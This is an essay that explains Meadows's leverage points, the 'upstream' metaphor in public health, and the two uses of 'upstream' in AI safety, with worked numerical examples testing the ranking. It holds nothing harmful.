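# Leverage Points and the Meaning of "Upstream" in Systems Thinking, Public Health and AI Safety

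## Background on systems, causes of illness and AI models

People in public health call the causes that lie behind an illness "upstream", a word that comes from a story about a river. The sociologist John McKinlay retells it in *A Case For Refocusing Upstream* (1975). He heard it from his friend Irving Zola and traced it to an address Zola gave to a patients' association in 1970. A doctor standing beside a fast river hears a drowning man cry out. He jumps in, pulls the man to shore and gives him artificial respiration. Just as the man starts to breathe, the doctor hears another cry and jumps in again. This keeps happening, and the doctor is so busy with rescues that he has no time to see "who the hell is upstream pushing them all in."

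McKinlay thought most of the money and work in health went into rescues of this kind. He granted that they did some short-term good and that people in the water have urgent needs. But he wanted attention to move upstream, where he expected to find, among others, companies that profit from what makes people ill.

Read literally, the story is about a doctor with too little time. If he walks up the bank for an hour, people will drown while he is gone. He doesn't know how long the walk is or whether he could stop whoever he finds at the end of it, but he might still do more good in that hour than in any other.

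Systems analysts study how the parts of something produce its behaviour together. Like doctors, they ask where limited effort should go, but they ask it about systems of any kind. They look for leverage points, which are places in a system where a small change produces a large change in the system's behaviour. Donella Meadows, an environmental scientist, wrote the best-known list of leverage points, which ranks twelve of them by power. People who work on AI safety face the same question, since they can work on the AI itself or on the companies, laws and habits around it.

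### Stocks, flows and feedback

Meadows's primer *Thinking in Systems* (2008) defines a system as a set of elements, connected and organised in a way that achieves something. In a football team, the elements include the players and the ball, the connections include the rules and the coach's strategy, and the purpose may be to win or just to get some exercise. The team is still a football team if every player is replaced, but not if its rules are swapped for those of basketball. Meadows thought this was typical of systems. People notice the elements first, but changing them often has the least effect, though not always. A new leader, for example, may or may not change a country's direction.

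Her model of how systems behave over time starts with a bathtub. The water in the tub is a stock, a quantity that accumulates. The faucet and the drain control the flows, which are the rates at which the stock fills and empties. As long as the flows hold steady, the arithmetic is:

level now = level at the start + (inflow − outflow) × time

Suppose the tub holds 50 gallons and someone pulls the plug, draining 5 gallons a minute. After five minutes it is half empty. If someone then opens the faucet to 5 gallons a minute, the level stays at 25 gallons even though water keeps flowing in and out. Meadows calls this dynamic equilibrium. If the faucet runs at 7 gallons a minute instead, the level rises by 2 gallons a minute, and at 4 it falls by 1.

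So there are two ways to raise a stock, and Meadows believed that people tend to miss one of them. They see that an economy can keep its oil for longer by finding new fields, and find it harder to see that burning less oil has the same effect. In her view people notice inflows more readily than outflows. The doctor in the river story has the opposite trouble. The people in the water are a stock, whoever is pushing them supplies the inflow, and he has spent his whole career on an outflow. (Drowning is the other outflow.)

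If ten people an hour go into the river and the doctor can get six out, he falls behind by four an hour, however good his technique. He could keep up if a fence cut the ten to five, or if a second doctor joined him. These numbers alone don't show which option is better. That depends on what each costs, how well it works and how soon. Meadows similarly notes that a company can enlarge its workforce by hiring more people or losing fewer, and that the two may differ greatly in cost.

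"How soon" matters because stocks change slowly. A bather can turn off a faucet in a second, but a 50-gallon tub draining at 5 gallons a minute still takes ten minutes to empty. Meadows's larger example is ozone-destroying pollution, which took decades to build up and will take decades to clear. A fence across the riverbank would do nothing for the people already in the water, so somebody who counted rescues the next morning might decide that the fence had failed. Meadows advised learning how fast a stock can change before giving up on a policy. She also saw a benefit in the delay, since it leaves time to try something and revise it.

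So far, the water level in the tub has not affected the faucet or the drain. A feedback loop exists when a change in a stock alters the flows into or out of that same stock. If a bather who wants 30 gallons opens the faucet when the level is low and closes it when the level is high, the tub has a balancing loop, which is feedback that pushes a stock back towards a goal. Balancing loops can also work without a person. Hot coffee in a room at 18°C cools quickly at first and then more slowly, because the rate depends on the gap between the coffee's temperature and the room's. If the gap halves every three minutes, coffee that starts at 90°C is at 54°C after three minutes, 36°C after six and 27°C after nine. Iced coffee warms towards 18°C in the same way. Balancing loops keep systems stable, but this also frustrates people who want to change those systems, because a loop whose goal hasn't changed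 will work against them.

In a reinforcing loop, more of something produces still more of it. A savings account with $1,000 at 5% interest earns $50 in the first year and $52.50 in the second, because the first year's interest adds to the stock that earns interest. Reinforcing loops can also cause damage. Eroded soil supports fewer plants, which leaves fewer roots to hold the soil, so more of it washes away. Meadows elsewhere uses the older names, negative feedback for balancing loops and positive feedback for reinforcing ones. In these names, "positive" and "negative" do not mean good and bad.

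Loops can also fail when information arrives late or reaches the wrong person, or when the response is too weak. Suppose a bather wants 30 gallons in a tub that is gaining 5 gallons a minute, but relies on a reading that is two minutes old. By the time the reading shows 30 gallons, the tub holds 40, even though the bather had the right goal and a working faucet.

### Proximal and distal causes

The conference where McKinlay spoke had asked him about heart disease, which illustrates well what "upstream" means to people who study causes. The World Health Organization's *World Health Report 2002* separates proximal causes, which produce a disease directly or almost directly, from distal causes, which lie further back and act through other causes.

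The causes of a heart attack inside the body include high blood pressure, high cholesterol and trouble with glucose metabolism. Smoking, diet, drinking and lack of exercise contribute to these conditions, and the WHO report calls those behaviours proximal causes. The distal causes are income, education and occupation, which affect who smokes, what people eat and how much they move about. The physician Michael Marmot calls the distal causes "the causes of the causes", a phrase that has stuck, and *Evidence for Health III* uses it to explain why risky habits are more common in some parts of a population than in others. Upstream here means further back in the chain of causes. It usually means earlier in time as well, and decades can separate the first cause from the heart attack.

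According to the WHO report, causal certainty tends to fall and complexity tends to rise with distance from the disease. A doctor can measure a patient's cholesterol, prescribe a drug and measure it again. It is much harder to say what a higher income would have done for the same patient's heart, because that depends on what the money changed, and when. But a distal cause can act on many proximal ones at once. Income affects smoking, diet and exercise together, so changing it could in principle do far more than changing any one of them. The report calls these effects "amplifying". Trials are needed to show whether measures aimed at distal causes deliver such gains in practice.

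The two kinds of cause also overlap. *Life Trajectories, Biomedical Evidence, and Lessons for Policies* counts poor housing as both, because it is part of a person's immediate surroundings and also part of their social position. Smoking is a proximal cause, but it is more common in some social groups than in others, so poverty harms the heart partly through smoking and partly in other ways.

This can mislead researchers who try to measure which cause matters more. Suppose that over some period 20 in every 1,000 poor men develop heart disease, compared with 10 in every 1,000 rich men, and that poverty causes the whole difference. In six of the ten extra cases, it does so by leading men to smoke. A researcher who compares poor and rich men with the same smoking habits will find a gap of about four, and may report that income matters less than smoking, even though poverty caused all ten extra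 cases. The WHO report warns that standard statistical methods can miss part of the effect of distal causes in this way when the same analysis includes more direct causes. It treats research on both kinds of cause as complementary.

### How developers build an AI model and others use it

An AI model is the trained component at the core of an AI product. Most current models are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple processing units. A model's weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections between these units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software.

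The report divides the work into six stages, which overlap in practice. The first stage is data. Developers (the organisations that train AI models) gather an immense number of examples from across the internet, which they and hired data workers clean, sort and label. Developers have their first chance to affect safety at this stage, because they can remove harmful material before the model learns from it.

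The next stage is pre-training. The developer feeds the data through the network, and each time the model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that it does a little better. A language model typically learns to predict the next piece of a text. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which the developer owns or rents. It produces a "base model", which has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any particular task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes pre-training as often the stage that needs the most computation and data. Few organisations can afford it. The International AI Safety Report put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

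Post-training, which includes fine-tuning, adapts the base model to a purpose. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a chosen set of examples, such as a large collection of radiology images. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards outputs it wants and penalises those it doesn't. People may judge the outputs, or, in mathematics and programming, a program may check whether the answer is right. Developers usually alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification. Post-training takes less computation than pre-training and much more human labour, though artificial training data has begun to reduce the labour. Until about 2025, most improvement came from bigger models and more pre-training. Since then, more of it has come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer.

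During system integration, engineers make the model usable by connecting it to an interface and tools, and they may add filters that block harmful requests or replies. Deployment makes the system available to customers or to staff inside the company that built it. Someone then has to monitor its performance, collect complaints and update it. What they learn can go into another round of fine-tuning, which creates a feedback loop that the river metaphor doesn't capture well.

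The organisation that deploys an AI model is not always the one that trained it. In November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives published an investigation of American companies that build on Chinese models. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists customer assistance, coding projects and stocktaking among the uses at the three companies examined. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the findings, *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on service providers' machines in the United States. An assistant built this way handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts.

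Qwen is "open-weight", which means that anyone can download its weights. Airbnb had not paid a Chinese developer for models and had no commercial agreement with one. The company that trained a model may therefore have no dealings with the company whose customers talk to it. The developer also cannot recall the weights once they are released, and the International AI Safety Report adds that the safeguards on such models are easier to remove.

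### Two places called upstream

Many AI safety researchers use "upstream" to refer to the training of the AI model. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) use "upstream safety" for how developers train models, test their capabilities and restrict them, and "downstream safety" for the older engineering practice of judging a product where people will use it. They give the example of a humanoid robot, which poses different risks in a care home and in a factory. This usage follows the order of production, in which the model comes early. Sociotechnical critics, who treat technology, people, organisations and rules as one system that produces harm or safety together, follow the order of causes instead. On their view, training a model is already far downstream of the institutions, incentives and social conditions that determine what companies build and whom it affects.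 Both groups therefore say that they are the ones going upstream.

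## Meadows's twelve places to intervene in a system

In the early 1990s, Donella Meadows attended a meeting about the new global trade regime, which then meant the North American Free Trade Agreement and the treaties that led to the World Trade Organization. By her own account, she grew angry because the people around her were inventing a huge new system without knowing how it would behave, and they proposed to control it with small adjustments to numbers and weak balancing loops. She went to a flip chart and listed nine places to intervene in a system. One person called the list brilliant, and another was confused by it.

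Meadows explained her thinking in a 1997 article for the magazine *Whole Earth*, which *Nonprofit Quarterly* reprinted in 2015. Her longer essay *Leverage Points* (1999) lists twelve places to intervene in a system. The Donella Meadows Institute reports that readers open the essay more often than anything else in its archive.

Meadows trained at MIT under Jay Forrester, who built simulations of companies, cities and the world economy to see how their stocks and feedback loops behaved. She said the list distilled decades of such analysis by many people. The case for its order depends on the reason she gives for each rank, because she did not derive the order mathematically or test it in a trial.

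The numbering counts down, from the weakest place at twelve to the strongest at one.

| Rank in 1999 | Place to intervene | Position in 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Numbers (parameters) | 9 |
| 11 | Size of buffers | Discussed under 8 |
| 10 | Physical structure of stocks and flows | 8 |
| 9 | Length of delays | Discussed under 9 |
| 8 | Strength of balancing loops | 7 |
| 7 | Gain of reinforcing loops | 6 |
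| 6 | Information flows | 5 |
| 5 | Rules | 4 |
| 4 | Self-organisation | 3 |
| 3 | Goals | 2 |
| 2 | Paradigms | 1 |
| 1 | Power to transcend paradigms | 0 |

The list grew from nine places to twelve with little new material. Meadows had already written about buffers and delays in 1997, under other headings, and had added a tenth item numbered zero. Her two accounts of the flip chart don't quite match. In the 1997 article, physical stocks and flows are eighth and self-organisation is third. In the 1999 essay, material flows are sixth, above both kinds of feedback loop, and the distribution of power over the rules is third.

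### Numbers, buffers and physical structure

Meadows ranks numbers, or parameters, last. A parameter sets how far and how fast a faucet turns when a stock is away from its goal. Examples include tax rates, the minimum wage and the amount of land a country sets aside for conservation. Her main example is the US national debt, which she pictures as a bathtub of negative money. Congress and the president constantly argue over rates of tax and spending, while the debt keeps growing, faster in some years than in others. (The federal budget did run a surplus from 1998 to 2001, but deficits then returned.) Meadows also counts replacing officials as a change of this kind, because the new officials control the same faucets.

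Meadows guessed that 95 percent of our attention goes to numbers, but she thought they had little power because changing them rarely changes a system's behaviour. By behaviour she means its pattern over time, such as growth, stagnation or wild swings. Central banks keep adjusting interest rates, for instance, and economies still have booms and slumps.

This standard can make a useful measure look trivial. Suppose 100 people have flu and each infects two others, so cases double with every round of infection. The tenth round has 102,400 new cases. If people take precautions and each patient infects only 1.8 others, the tenth round has about 35,700. The epidemic is still growing exponentially, so its behaviour in Meadows's sense is the same, but tens of thousands fewer people fall ill in that round alone. Now suppose each patient infects 1.1 others to begin with. The same reduction of 0.2 lowers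 this to 0.9, so the epidemic dies out, and the tenth round has 35 cases instead of 259.

Meadows granted that parameters matter in the short term and to the people they directly affect. She also made an exception for numbers that move into a range where they trigger a change in something higher on the list, as the drop from 1.1 to 0.9 does in a reinforcing loop. But she thought these critical numbers were much rarer than people suppose, because most systems have evolved or been designed to stay out of sensitive ranges. In Forrester's simulation of the world, raising the growth rate of capital eventually pushes the economy into oscillation and then chaos, but only at a rate equivalent to the economy doubling in size within a year.

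Buffers, eleventh on the list, are stocks that are big relative to their flows. They steady a system by absorbing shocks. A shop that sells ten radios a day can go a week without a delivery if it keeps a hundred in the back room, but only a day if it keeps ten. A large buffer also costs money and makes the system slow to react, which is why many businesses moved to just-in-time inventories.

Meadows wrote that changing the size of a buffer can have "magical" leverage, but she ranks buffers near the bottom of her list because most of them are physical and hard to change. Soils in the eastern United States contain too little calcium to neutralise much acid rain, and a dam's concrete structure fixes its capacity. Her reason applies to soils and dams but not to a shop's inventory or a family's savings, which are also among her examples and which their owners change all the time.

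The tenth place is the physical structure of stocks and flows. Hungary's road builders routed all traffic crossing the country through the middle of Budapest. This caused much of the city's air pollution and many of its delays, and traffic lights and speed limits could do little about either. The only real cure for a bad layout is to rebuild it, which is slow and expensive where it is possible at all. Policy cannot change some structures, such as the age structure of a population after a baby boom, which fills the primary schools, then the universities, then the pension rolls.

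Meadows's low rank for physical structure applies to systems that already exist. She says the leverage lies in designing the structure properly in the first place, and that afterwards people can only learn its bottlenecks and avoid straining them. By that reasoning, physical structure would rank far higher for a system still being designed, as the trade regime was when she first wrote the list on a flip chart.

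### Delays and feedback loops

Delays are ninth on the list. Meadows once stayed in an old London hotel where the shower took at least a minute to respond to the faucet, so the water kept swinging between hot and cold as she adjusted it. Suppose the faucet is set to 20°C and the bather wants 38°C. Once a minute she corrects the setting by the full gap she feels, but the water reaching her left the faucet a minute ago. Her settings run 20, 38, 56, 56, 38, 20, 20, 38, and keep repeating this cycle. If she corrects only half the gap each time, they run 20, 29, 38, 42.5, 42.5, 40.25, 38, and soon settle close to 38.

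According to Meadows, the effect of a delay depends on its length relative to how fast the system is changing. Power stations take years to build and then last about thirty more, so electricity industries all over the world have alternated between too much capacity and too little. Because of a delay, a system can pass a point of no return before anyone reacts. Very short delays also cause trouble, because people overreact to every small change.

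Meadows says she would have ranked delays high, except that people can seldom change them. Forests and children, for example, grow at their own pace. It is usually easier to slow down the change that the loop has to keep up with. The bather's remedy is similar, since she leaves the delay alone and makes smaller corrections. But it is also a problem for the ranking. Turning a faucet half as far is a change of parameter, the weakest kind of intervention on the list, yet here it turns an endlessly swinging temperature into a steady one. Meadows can reply that this is one of her critical numbers, but one has to work through the loop to find that out, because the parameter's rank doesn't show it.

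Balancing loops are eighth on Meadows's list, which moves at this point from the physical side of a system to its information and control, where she expected more leverage. The intervention is to change the loop's strength, which depends on how quickly and accurately it detects a departure from its goal and how forcefully it responds. The loop has to be strong relative to whatever it is correcting. A furnace that keeps a house warm on a cold day will fail if someone opens all the windows. Meadows gives the example of fishing. Traditional controls were enough to protect fish until radar and drift nets allowed a few boats to wipe them out, which the same controls were too weak to prevent.

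She also warned against removing feedback loops that seldom operate, such as the emergency cooling in a nuclear plant. They look like a waste of money, and removing them has no immediate effect, but it narrows the range of conditions the system can survive.

Meadows gives pollution taxes as an example of strengthening a balancing loop, although she also uses taxes as a standard example of a mere number. Both classifications can be right, because a new tax that makes a product's price reflect the damage it does can complete a loop that was missing a part, while raising that tax from 10 to 12 percent only adjusts the existing loop. A policy's place on the list therefore depends on what it does in a particular system and can't be determined from its name alone.

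The seventh leverage point is the gain of reinforcing loops, meaning how strongly each round feeds the next. Meadows ranks reducing this gain above strengthening the balancing loops because slower growth gives all of them more time to work. She compares it to slowing a car that is going too fast rather than asking for better brakes. Suppose a fishing fleet grows by 7 percent a year, and governments need ten years to agree on a limit. The fleet will have nearly doubled by then. At 3.5 percent a year it will have grown by about 41 percent, and a limit that would have come too late in the first case may still save the fish.

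Meadows also describes reinforcing loops that don't involve physical growth, such as "success to the successful" loops, in which winning provides the means to win again. She argues that any reinforcing loop left unchecked eventually destroys its system. Usually a balancing loop stops it first, though often in a grim way, as when an epidemic ends because there is no one left to infect.

### Information, rules and self-organisation

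Information flows rank sixth. Sometimes a system has trouble because it lacks a feedback loop, and the people who make a decision never learn its results. Meadows again uses fishing as her example. The people deciding whether to buy another boat aren't told that the fish population is shrinking. She argues that the price of fish, which economists might expect to provide this feedback, instead encourages them to buy, because scarcity raises the price and makes another boat more profitable.

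A new flow of information can create the missing feedback loop, and it usually costs less than rebuilding anything physical. Meadows's best-known examples are electricity meters that residents can see and a US law that made factories publish their emissions. The information has to reach the right people in a compelling form. If every farmer above an aquifer learns that the water is dropping, they may race to pump out what is left. A water price that climbs steeply once pumping outpaces the refill would work better. She also imagined a rule requiring any town or company that takes water from a river to put its intake pipe just downstream of its own waste pipe. She thought the public likes such measures but people in power don't, because they tend to avoid accountability for their decisions.

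The pipe example involves a rule as much as a flow of information, and rules are fifth on Meadows's list. Rules set what people in a system may do and what happens if they do something else. Meadows asked her students to imagine a college where the students graded the teachers, or where each class received a single grade as a group. The buildings, budget and people could stay the same, but everyone would behave differently. Rules outrank information partly because they determine who gets it. Meadows considers constitutions stronger than ordinary laws, and laws stronger than incentives and informal agreements.

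People who can change a system's rules have more power than those who only follow them, which is why lobbyists gather where legislators write laws. Meadows objected to the trade regime for the same reason. She believed that corporations had designed its rules for their own benefit, that its closed meetings kept out feedback from everyone else, and that it would push countries to compete in weakening their environmental and social protections. She based this prediction on the structure of the rules and cited no country that had weakened its protections.

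Self-organisation, in fourth place, is a system's power to change its own structure by adding or removing loops, rules or physical parts. It ranks above the rules because it includes the power to change them and everything lower on the list. The human immune system does something like this when it develops a response to a germ it has not encountered before. Meadows describes three parts of the process: a stock of varied material, a source of new variations and a test that selects among them. In evolution, these are DNA, mutation and natural selection. In technology, they are accumulated knowledge, human inventiveness, and selection by what the market rewards or governments will fund.

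Intervening at this level therefore means protecting variety and leaving room for experiments. Meadows called it "obvious but unpopular", because encouraging diversity means giving up control. The risk is that self-organisation can transform a system in a direction that nobody wants. Bacteria, for example, become resistant to antibiotics through this process of variation and selection.

### Goals and paradigms

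Goals are third on the list. Meadows means the goal of the whole system, not of a single balancing loop, and she thinks the people inside the system often fail to recognise it. Most corporations would say their goal is profit. Meadows regards profit as a condition for survival, and says the actual goal is to grow and to bring more of the world under the corporation's control. Goals rank above self-organisation because a system's inventiveness ends up serving its goal. If the goal is central control, for instance, people with new ideas will come under pressure to conform.

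Meadows argues that replacing the people in a system generally has little effect, except when the new person is at the top and can change the system's goal. Her example is Ronald Reagan, who told Americans that the aim was to get government off their backs. In her view, he changed behaviour well beyond the United States, though she concedes that larger changes in the system let him get away with it. That is a large concession, because the same changes might have produced much of the shift under another president.

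The claim that goals are powerful also risks being circular. In *Thinking in Systems*, Meadows advises readers to work out a system's purpose by watching what it does, and to distrust stated purposes. This is sensible advice, but if behaviour is the only evidence for a goal, then "a new goal changes the behaviour" is nearly true by definition. The claim is empirical only if one can identify the new goal before seeing the behaviour change.

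Many systems have several goals at once. *‘Chains of leverage’ as way to identify and foster transformative potential* (Riechers, Schaal-Lagodzinski and colleagues, 2025) describes the Jimma zone in southwestern Ethiopia, where most of the roughly three million people live from subsistence farming. The national government and the villages both wanted people to have enough food. The government's development plans pursued cash flow and productivity, while the villagers' long-standing customs of sharing labour and knowledge served to give everyone a secure livelihood. The government's institutions are now eroding the villagers' own because the government has more power. Anyone trying to "change the goal" of this system would first have to decide whose goal to change.

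Paradigms, second on Meadows's list, are a society's shared beliefs about how the world works, which people rarely state because everyone already knows them. Her examples include the beliefs that growth is good and that a person can own land. She took her account of how paradigms act from one of Forrester's sayings about taxes. A society has a shared idea of a fair distribution of taxes, and whatever the law, people will use exemptions, cheating and constant complaint to push the actual distribution towards it. The paradigm therefore works like the goal of a balancing loop, and people will slowly undo a reform that ignores it. This is an experienced modeller's observation, and Meadows offers no tax data to support it, though the mechanism is clear enough to test.

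Meadows ranks the power to transcend paradigms first. This means realising that no worldview is "true", including one's own. She says a person who grasps this can choose whichever paradigm helps with the purpose at hand, and that people in this state throw off addictions, bring down empires and sometimes get burned at the stake. It is an odd item on the list because the other eleven are features of a system, while this one is a state of mind in a person looking at it. Few people have tried to make policy out of it. *Drivers of sustainability transformations* (Linnér and Wibeck, 2021) compared Meadows's twelve places with four published sets of proposals for transforming societies and found that the proposals touched this one least. New technology mostly worked on delays and balancing loops, and governance on self-organisation and goals.

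### The order beneath the list

The twelve places run roughly from things to ideas. Riechers, Loos and colleagues (2021), in *Key advantages of the leverage points perspective to shape human-nature relations*, use a grouping from earlier work that makes this easier to see. Numbers, buffers and physical structure are "parameters", a broader use of the word than Meadows's own. Delays and the two kinds of loop are "feedbacks". Information, rules and self-organisation are the system's "design", and goals and the two items about paradigms are its "intent". The paper calls the first six places shallow and the last six deep.

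Meadows reasons that each level in the upper half of the list produces the ones below it. People who believe that growth is good will give their institutions the goal of growing, and then write rules that favour it. The rules determine who gets information and who can ignore it, which eventually shapes what people build, such as roads or fishing fleets. Meadows calls paradigms "the sources of systems" for this reason. On this account, a change near the top should spread to all the levels below, while a change near the bottom leaves the higher-level causes in place.

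In the paper on Ethiopia, Riechers and colleagues argue that changes low on the list can also lead to changes higher up. A change in parameters can lead people to question a system's goals, or help new goals take hold. They recommend looking for "chains of leverage", in which changes at several depths support one another. If they are right, a measure's rank does not determine how far its effects will spread, and a modest measure might be worth taking for the later changes it makes possible.

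The lower half of the list is ordered by more than one principle. Numbers are at the bottom because changing them rarely changes a system's behaviour. Reinforcing loops rank above balancing loops because slowing growth gives a system more time to adjust. Buffers, physical structure and delays rank low because they are hard to change.

### Why difficulty counts against dams and not against beliefs

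Meadows ranks buffers, physical structure and delays low because they are of little use to someone who can't change them, not because she thinks they are unimportant. She thinks a system's physical structure, for instance, can affect it enormously.

Meadows anticipated the objection that paradigms, too, belong at the bottom of the list because they are harder to change than anything else about a system. She answered that nothing about changing a paradigm is physical, expensive or even slow. In a single person, it can happen in a millisecond, with "a click in the mind".

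That may be true of a single person, but the paradigm that produces a society's goals and rules is, by Meadows's own definition, an idea its members share, so one member's change of mind barely affects it. In 1997 she admitted that individuals and societies resist challenges to their paradigm harder than any other kind of change. In the 1999 essay she says this only of societies. Leaving out individuals makes her defence more consistent, but it doesn't resolve the difficulty, which was always how to change a society's paradigm.

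Meadows's own bathtub analogy shows why a widely held belief can be slow to change, even if each person can change their mind in an instant. The people who hold the belief are a stock, which drains only as fast as they actually give it up. If 100 million adults hold a belief and two million a year give it up, with nobody taking it up, half of them will still hold it after 25 years, nearly as long as the 30 years or so that a power station lasts. Her advice on changing a paradigm, which she took from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, also sounds like years of work. She tells reformers to keep pointing out where the old paradigm fails, speak confidently from the new one, get people who share it into positions of visibility and power, and spend their time on the open-minded middle rather than on reactionaries.

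Part of her answer is sound. Structures take time to build and children take time to grow up, and persuasion can't shorten either process. Beliefs have no such minimum time, so a paradigm might occasionally shift fast. But to justify ranking paradigms second, we would need to know how often such shifts happen when people try to bring them about. Meadows mentions Copernicus, Kepler, Einstein and Adam Smith, who all succeeded, but nobody who tried to change a paradigm and failed. Her examples are therefore evidence that a new paradigm has large effects once it arrives, but they don't show whether it is worth trying to bring one about.

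The value of aiming for a higher leverage point depends heavily on the odds of success. Suppose a new paradigm would do a hundred times as much good as a stricter pollution standard, but a campaign for the paradigm has one chance in 200 of success and a campaign for the standard has one in two. On average, the two campaigns would do equal good. If the paradigm campaign had one chance in 50, it would do four times as much good as the other on average, and with one chance in 1,000 it would do a fifth as much. Meadows gives no odds, and it is hard to see how anyone could estimate them well.

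The defence fails because Meadows uses two different scales. She ranks dams by what an attempt to change them is likely to achieve, and she ranks beliefs by how much would follow if they did change. Either scale would be reasonable if she kept to it. If she ranked everything by the effect of a successful change, paradigms would stay near the top, but buffers, physical structure and delays would have to move up. If she ranked everything by the likely result of an attempt, those three could stay where they are, but the high rank of paradigms would need evidence about how often attempts to change them succeed, which she doesn't supply.

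Later work on sustainability tends to separate how powerful a leverage point is from how hard it is to change. *Inside-out sustainability* describes worldviews and values as harder to work with than a system's parameters but much more able to transform the system. *Earth stewardship* says that leverage points differ in feasibility as well as in potential impact, and Riechers, Loos and colleagues call the deep ones "influential yet difficult to act upon". All three leave difficulty out of the ranking, so they can rank paradigms highly without claiming that they are easy to change.

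### Meadows's own cautions

Meadows wrote that the higher the leverage point, the more the system resists changing it, and that this is why societies tend to "rub out truly enlightened beings". If she is right, consistently accounting for difficulty in the ranking would lower the points at the top of her list the most.

Changes lower on the list also meet resistance. Allen and Malekpour (2023), in *Unlocking and accelerating transformations to the SDGs*, a review of research on how to speed up progress towards the UN's development goals, mention countries that repealed carbon prices or binding emissions targets after powerful interests lobbied against them. A carbon price is a tax or something close to it, which belongs in the lower half of the list. Resistance probably depends on who stands to lose, as well as on how deep the change goes.

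Meadows called the list tentative and its order "slithery", and said that every item has exceptions. She offered it as an invitation to think more broadly about changing systems, not as a recipe for finding leverage points. In her own work she moved up and down the list, trying whatever leverage points she could find. Linnér and Wibeck repeat her warning and add that the word "lever" suggests a simple machine where one push gives the desired result. They find "leverage points" less misleading because it draws attention to the different parts of a system and what each might do.

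The list also doesn't show which way to push. It ranks places by how much a push there changes the system, and people can push the wrong way. Forrester liked to say that people in companies know intuitively where the leverage points are. He would analyse a company, find a leverage point, and repeatedly discover that everyone was already pushing it in the wrong direction. He came to a similar conclusion about subsidised housing in cities. When the Club of Rome, an international group concerned with global problems, asked him how poverty, hunger and environmental destruction were connected, his simulation pointed to population and economic growth. Governments were promoting growth as the cure, but Forrester and Meadows concluded that it was among the causes.

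The warning follows from what a leverage point is, because if a small push has a large effect, so does a small push in the wrong direction. One can therefore accept it while doubting the story about companies, which comes from the consultant who did the analysing, and the conclusion about growth, which comes from a simulation that is only as good as Forrester's assumptions. Someone who misjudges a tax rate can change it back next year, and on Meadows's view the mistake will probably not matter much. A mistake about a society's goals does more damage, and by her account the system will resist the correction.

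## Whether the ranking of leverage points holds

Meadows doesn't say how to measure the size of a push on a leverage point or the size of its effect. Without a measure, nobody can check whether new information really outranks a new tax. Economists have one that suits the purpose. They call it elasticity, and it is the percentage change in an outcome for each 1 percent change in a lever, meaning whatever someone is adjusting:

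leverage = percentage change in the outcome ÷ percentage change in the lever

Suppose a town wants fewer deaths in house fires. If 1 percent more fire engines would cut deaths by 0.8 percent, and 1 percent more smoke alarms would cut them by 0.4 percent, fire engines have twice the leverage. But the extra engines might cost $100,000 and the extra alarms only $10,000. Each $10,000 would then cut deaths by 0.08 percent if spent on engines and 0.4 percent if spent on alarms, so alarms have five times the leverage per dollar.

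Elasticity measures how sensitive the system is, but before the town buys anything, it needs to know how much leverage it would get per unit of resources spent. Those resources should include time and political effort as well as money, which makes them hard to estimate. Meadows treats dams and beliefs inconsistently because she mixes these two measures.

Elasticity also doesn't apply to the upper half of her list. Nobody can increase a paradigm by 1 percent, or a feedback loop that doesn't exist yet. The best one can do is compare the system with and without the change, then divide the difference by what the change cost. A claim that information outranks taxes is therefore incomplete until someone specifies how much of each.

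### Growth, removal and delay

Meadows says that slowing a reinforcing loop is usually more powerful than strengthening the balancing loops that hold it back. This part of the ranking is simple enough to test with arithmetic.

Suppose a virus has infected 1,000 computers out of a very large number. Infected machines pass it on at a rate g of 0.12 a month, and technicians clean them at a rate r of 0.10 a month. The stock of infected machines then changes each month at

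(g − r) × the number infected

Since g is larger than r, the stock grows. The growth compounds continuously, so after t months the number infected is 1,000 × e^((g − r)t), where e is about 2.718. After a year it is about 1,271.

If g falls by 0.03, perhaps because more people install a security update, the stock shrinks by about 1 percent a month, and 887 machines are infected after a year. Raising r by 0.03, by adding technicians, also leaves 887. The stock's growth rate depends only on the difference between g and r, so in this case slowing the reinforcing loop is no better than strengthening the balancing one.

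The two differ slightly in elasticity. A 1 percent cut in g reduces the net growth rate by 6 percent, while a 1 percent rise in r reduces it by 5 percent. This difference arises only because the changes are measured in percentages. In any growing stock g is larger than r, so 1 percent of g is a larger amount. Costs can easily reverse the order. If the 1 percent cut in g costs $3,000 and the 1 percent rise in r costs $2,000, each $1,000 reduces net growth by 2 percent when spent on g and by 2.5 percent when spent on r.

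The elasticities also depend on the system's current state. If technicians were already cleaning machines at a rate of 0.119, the elasticity for g would be 120 instead of 6, and a 1 percent cut in g would turn growth into decline. Birney (2021), who trains people to work on systems change, worries that in practice the metaphor of leverage suggests linear change, when the system people are trying to change is itself changing.

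Taxes on wealth give the same result as the computers. A fortune that earns 5 percent a year grows at 4 percent whether the government takes a fifth of the income or 1 percent of the fortune. Yet the two taxes have different ranks on Meadows's list. The tax on income weakens a reinforcing loop, which is seventh, and the tax on the fortune strengthens a balancing loop, which is eighth.

But her argument was mainly about delay, which these examples leave out. Suppose nobody can clean the computers until a program that removes the virus is written, which takes ten months. During that time the stock grows at the full rate g, multiplying by e^1.2, or about 3.3, if g is 0.12, and by e^0.9, or about 2.5, if g is 0.09. A higher r has no effect on this peak because removal hasn't started.

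| Change made | Infected when removal starts | Infected at month 40 | Back to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,320 | 6,050 | Never |
| g lowered to 0.09 from the start | 2,460 | 1,822 | Month 100 |
| r raised to 0.13 once removal starts | 3,320 | 2,460 | Month 130 |
| Removal starts after 7.5 months | 2,460 | 4,711 | Never |

Lowering g is now clearly better than raising r by the same amount. From month ten both stocks shrink at the same rate, but the one with the higher r starts from a higher peak and stays 30 months behind. The technicians could catch up by month 40 if they raised r by 0.04 instead of 0.03. That would be enough if only the long-run number of infected machines matters, but it wouldn't help if the peak itself did lasting damage, for instance by shutting down a hospital.

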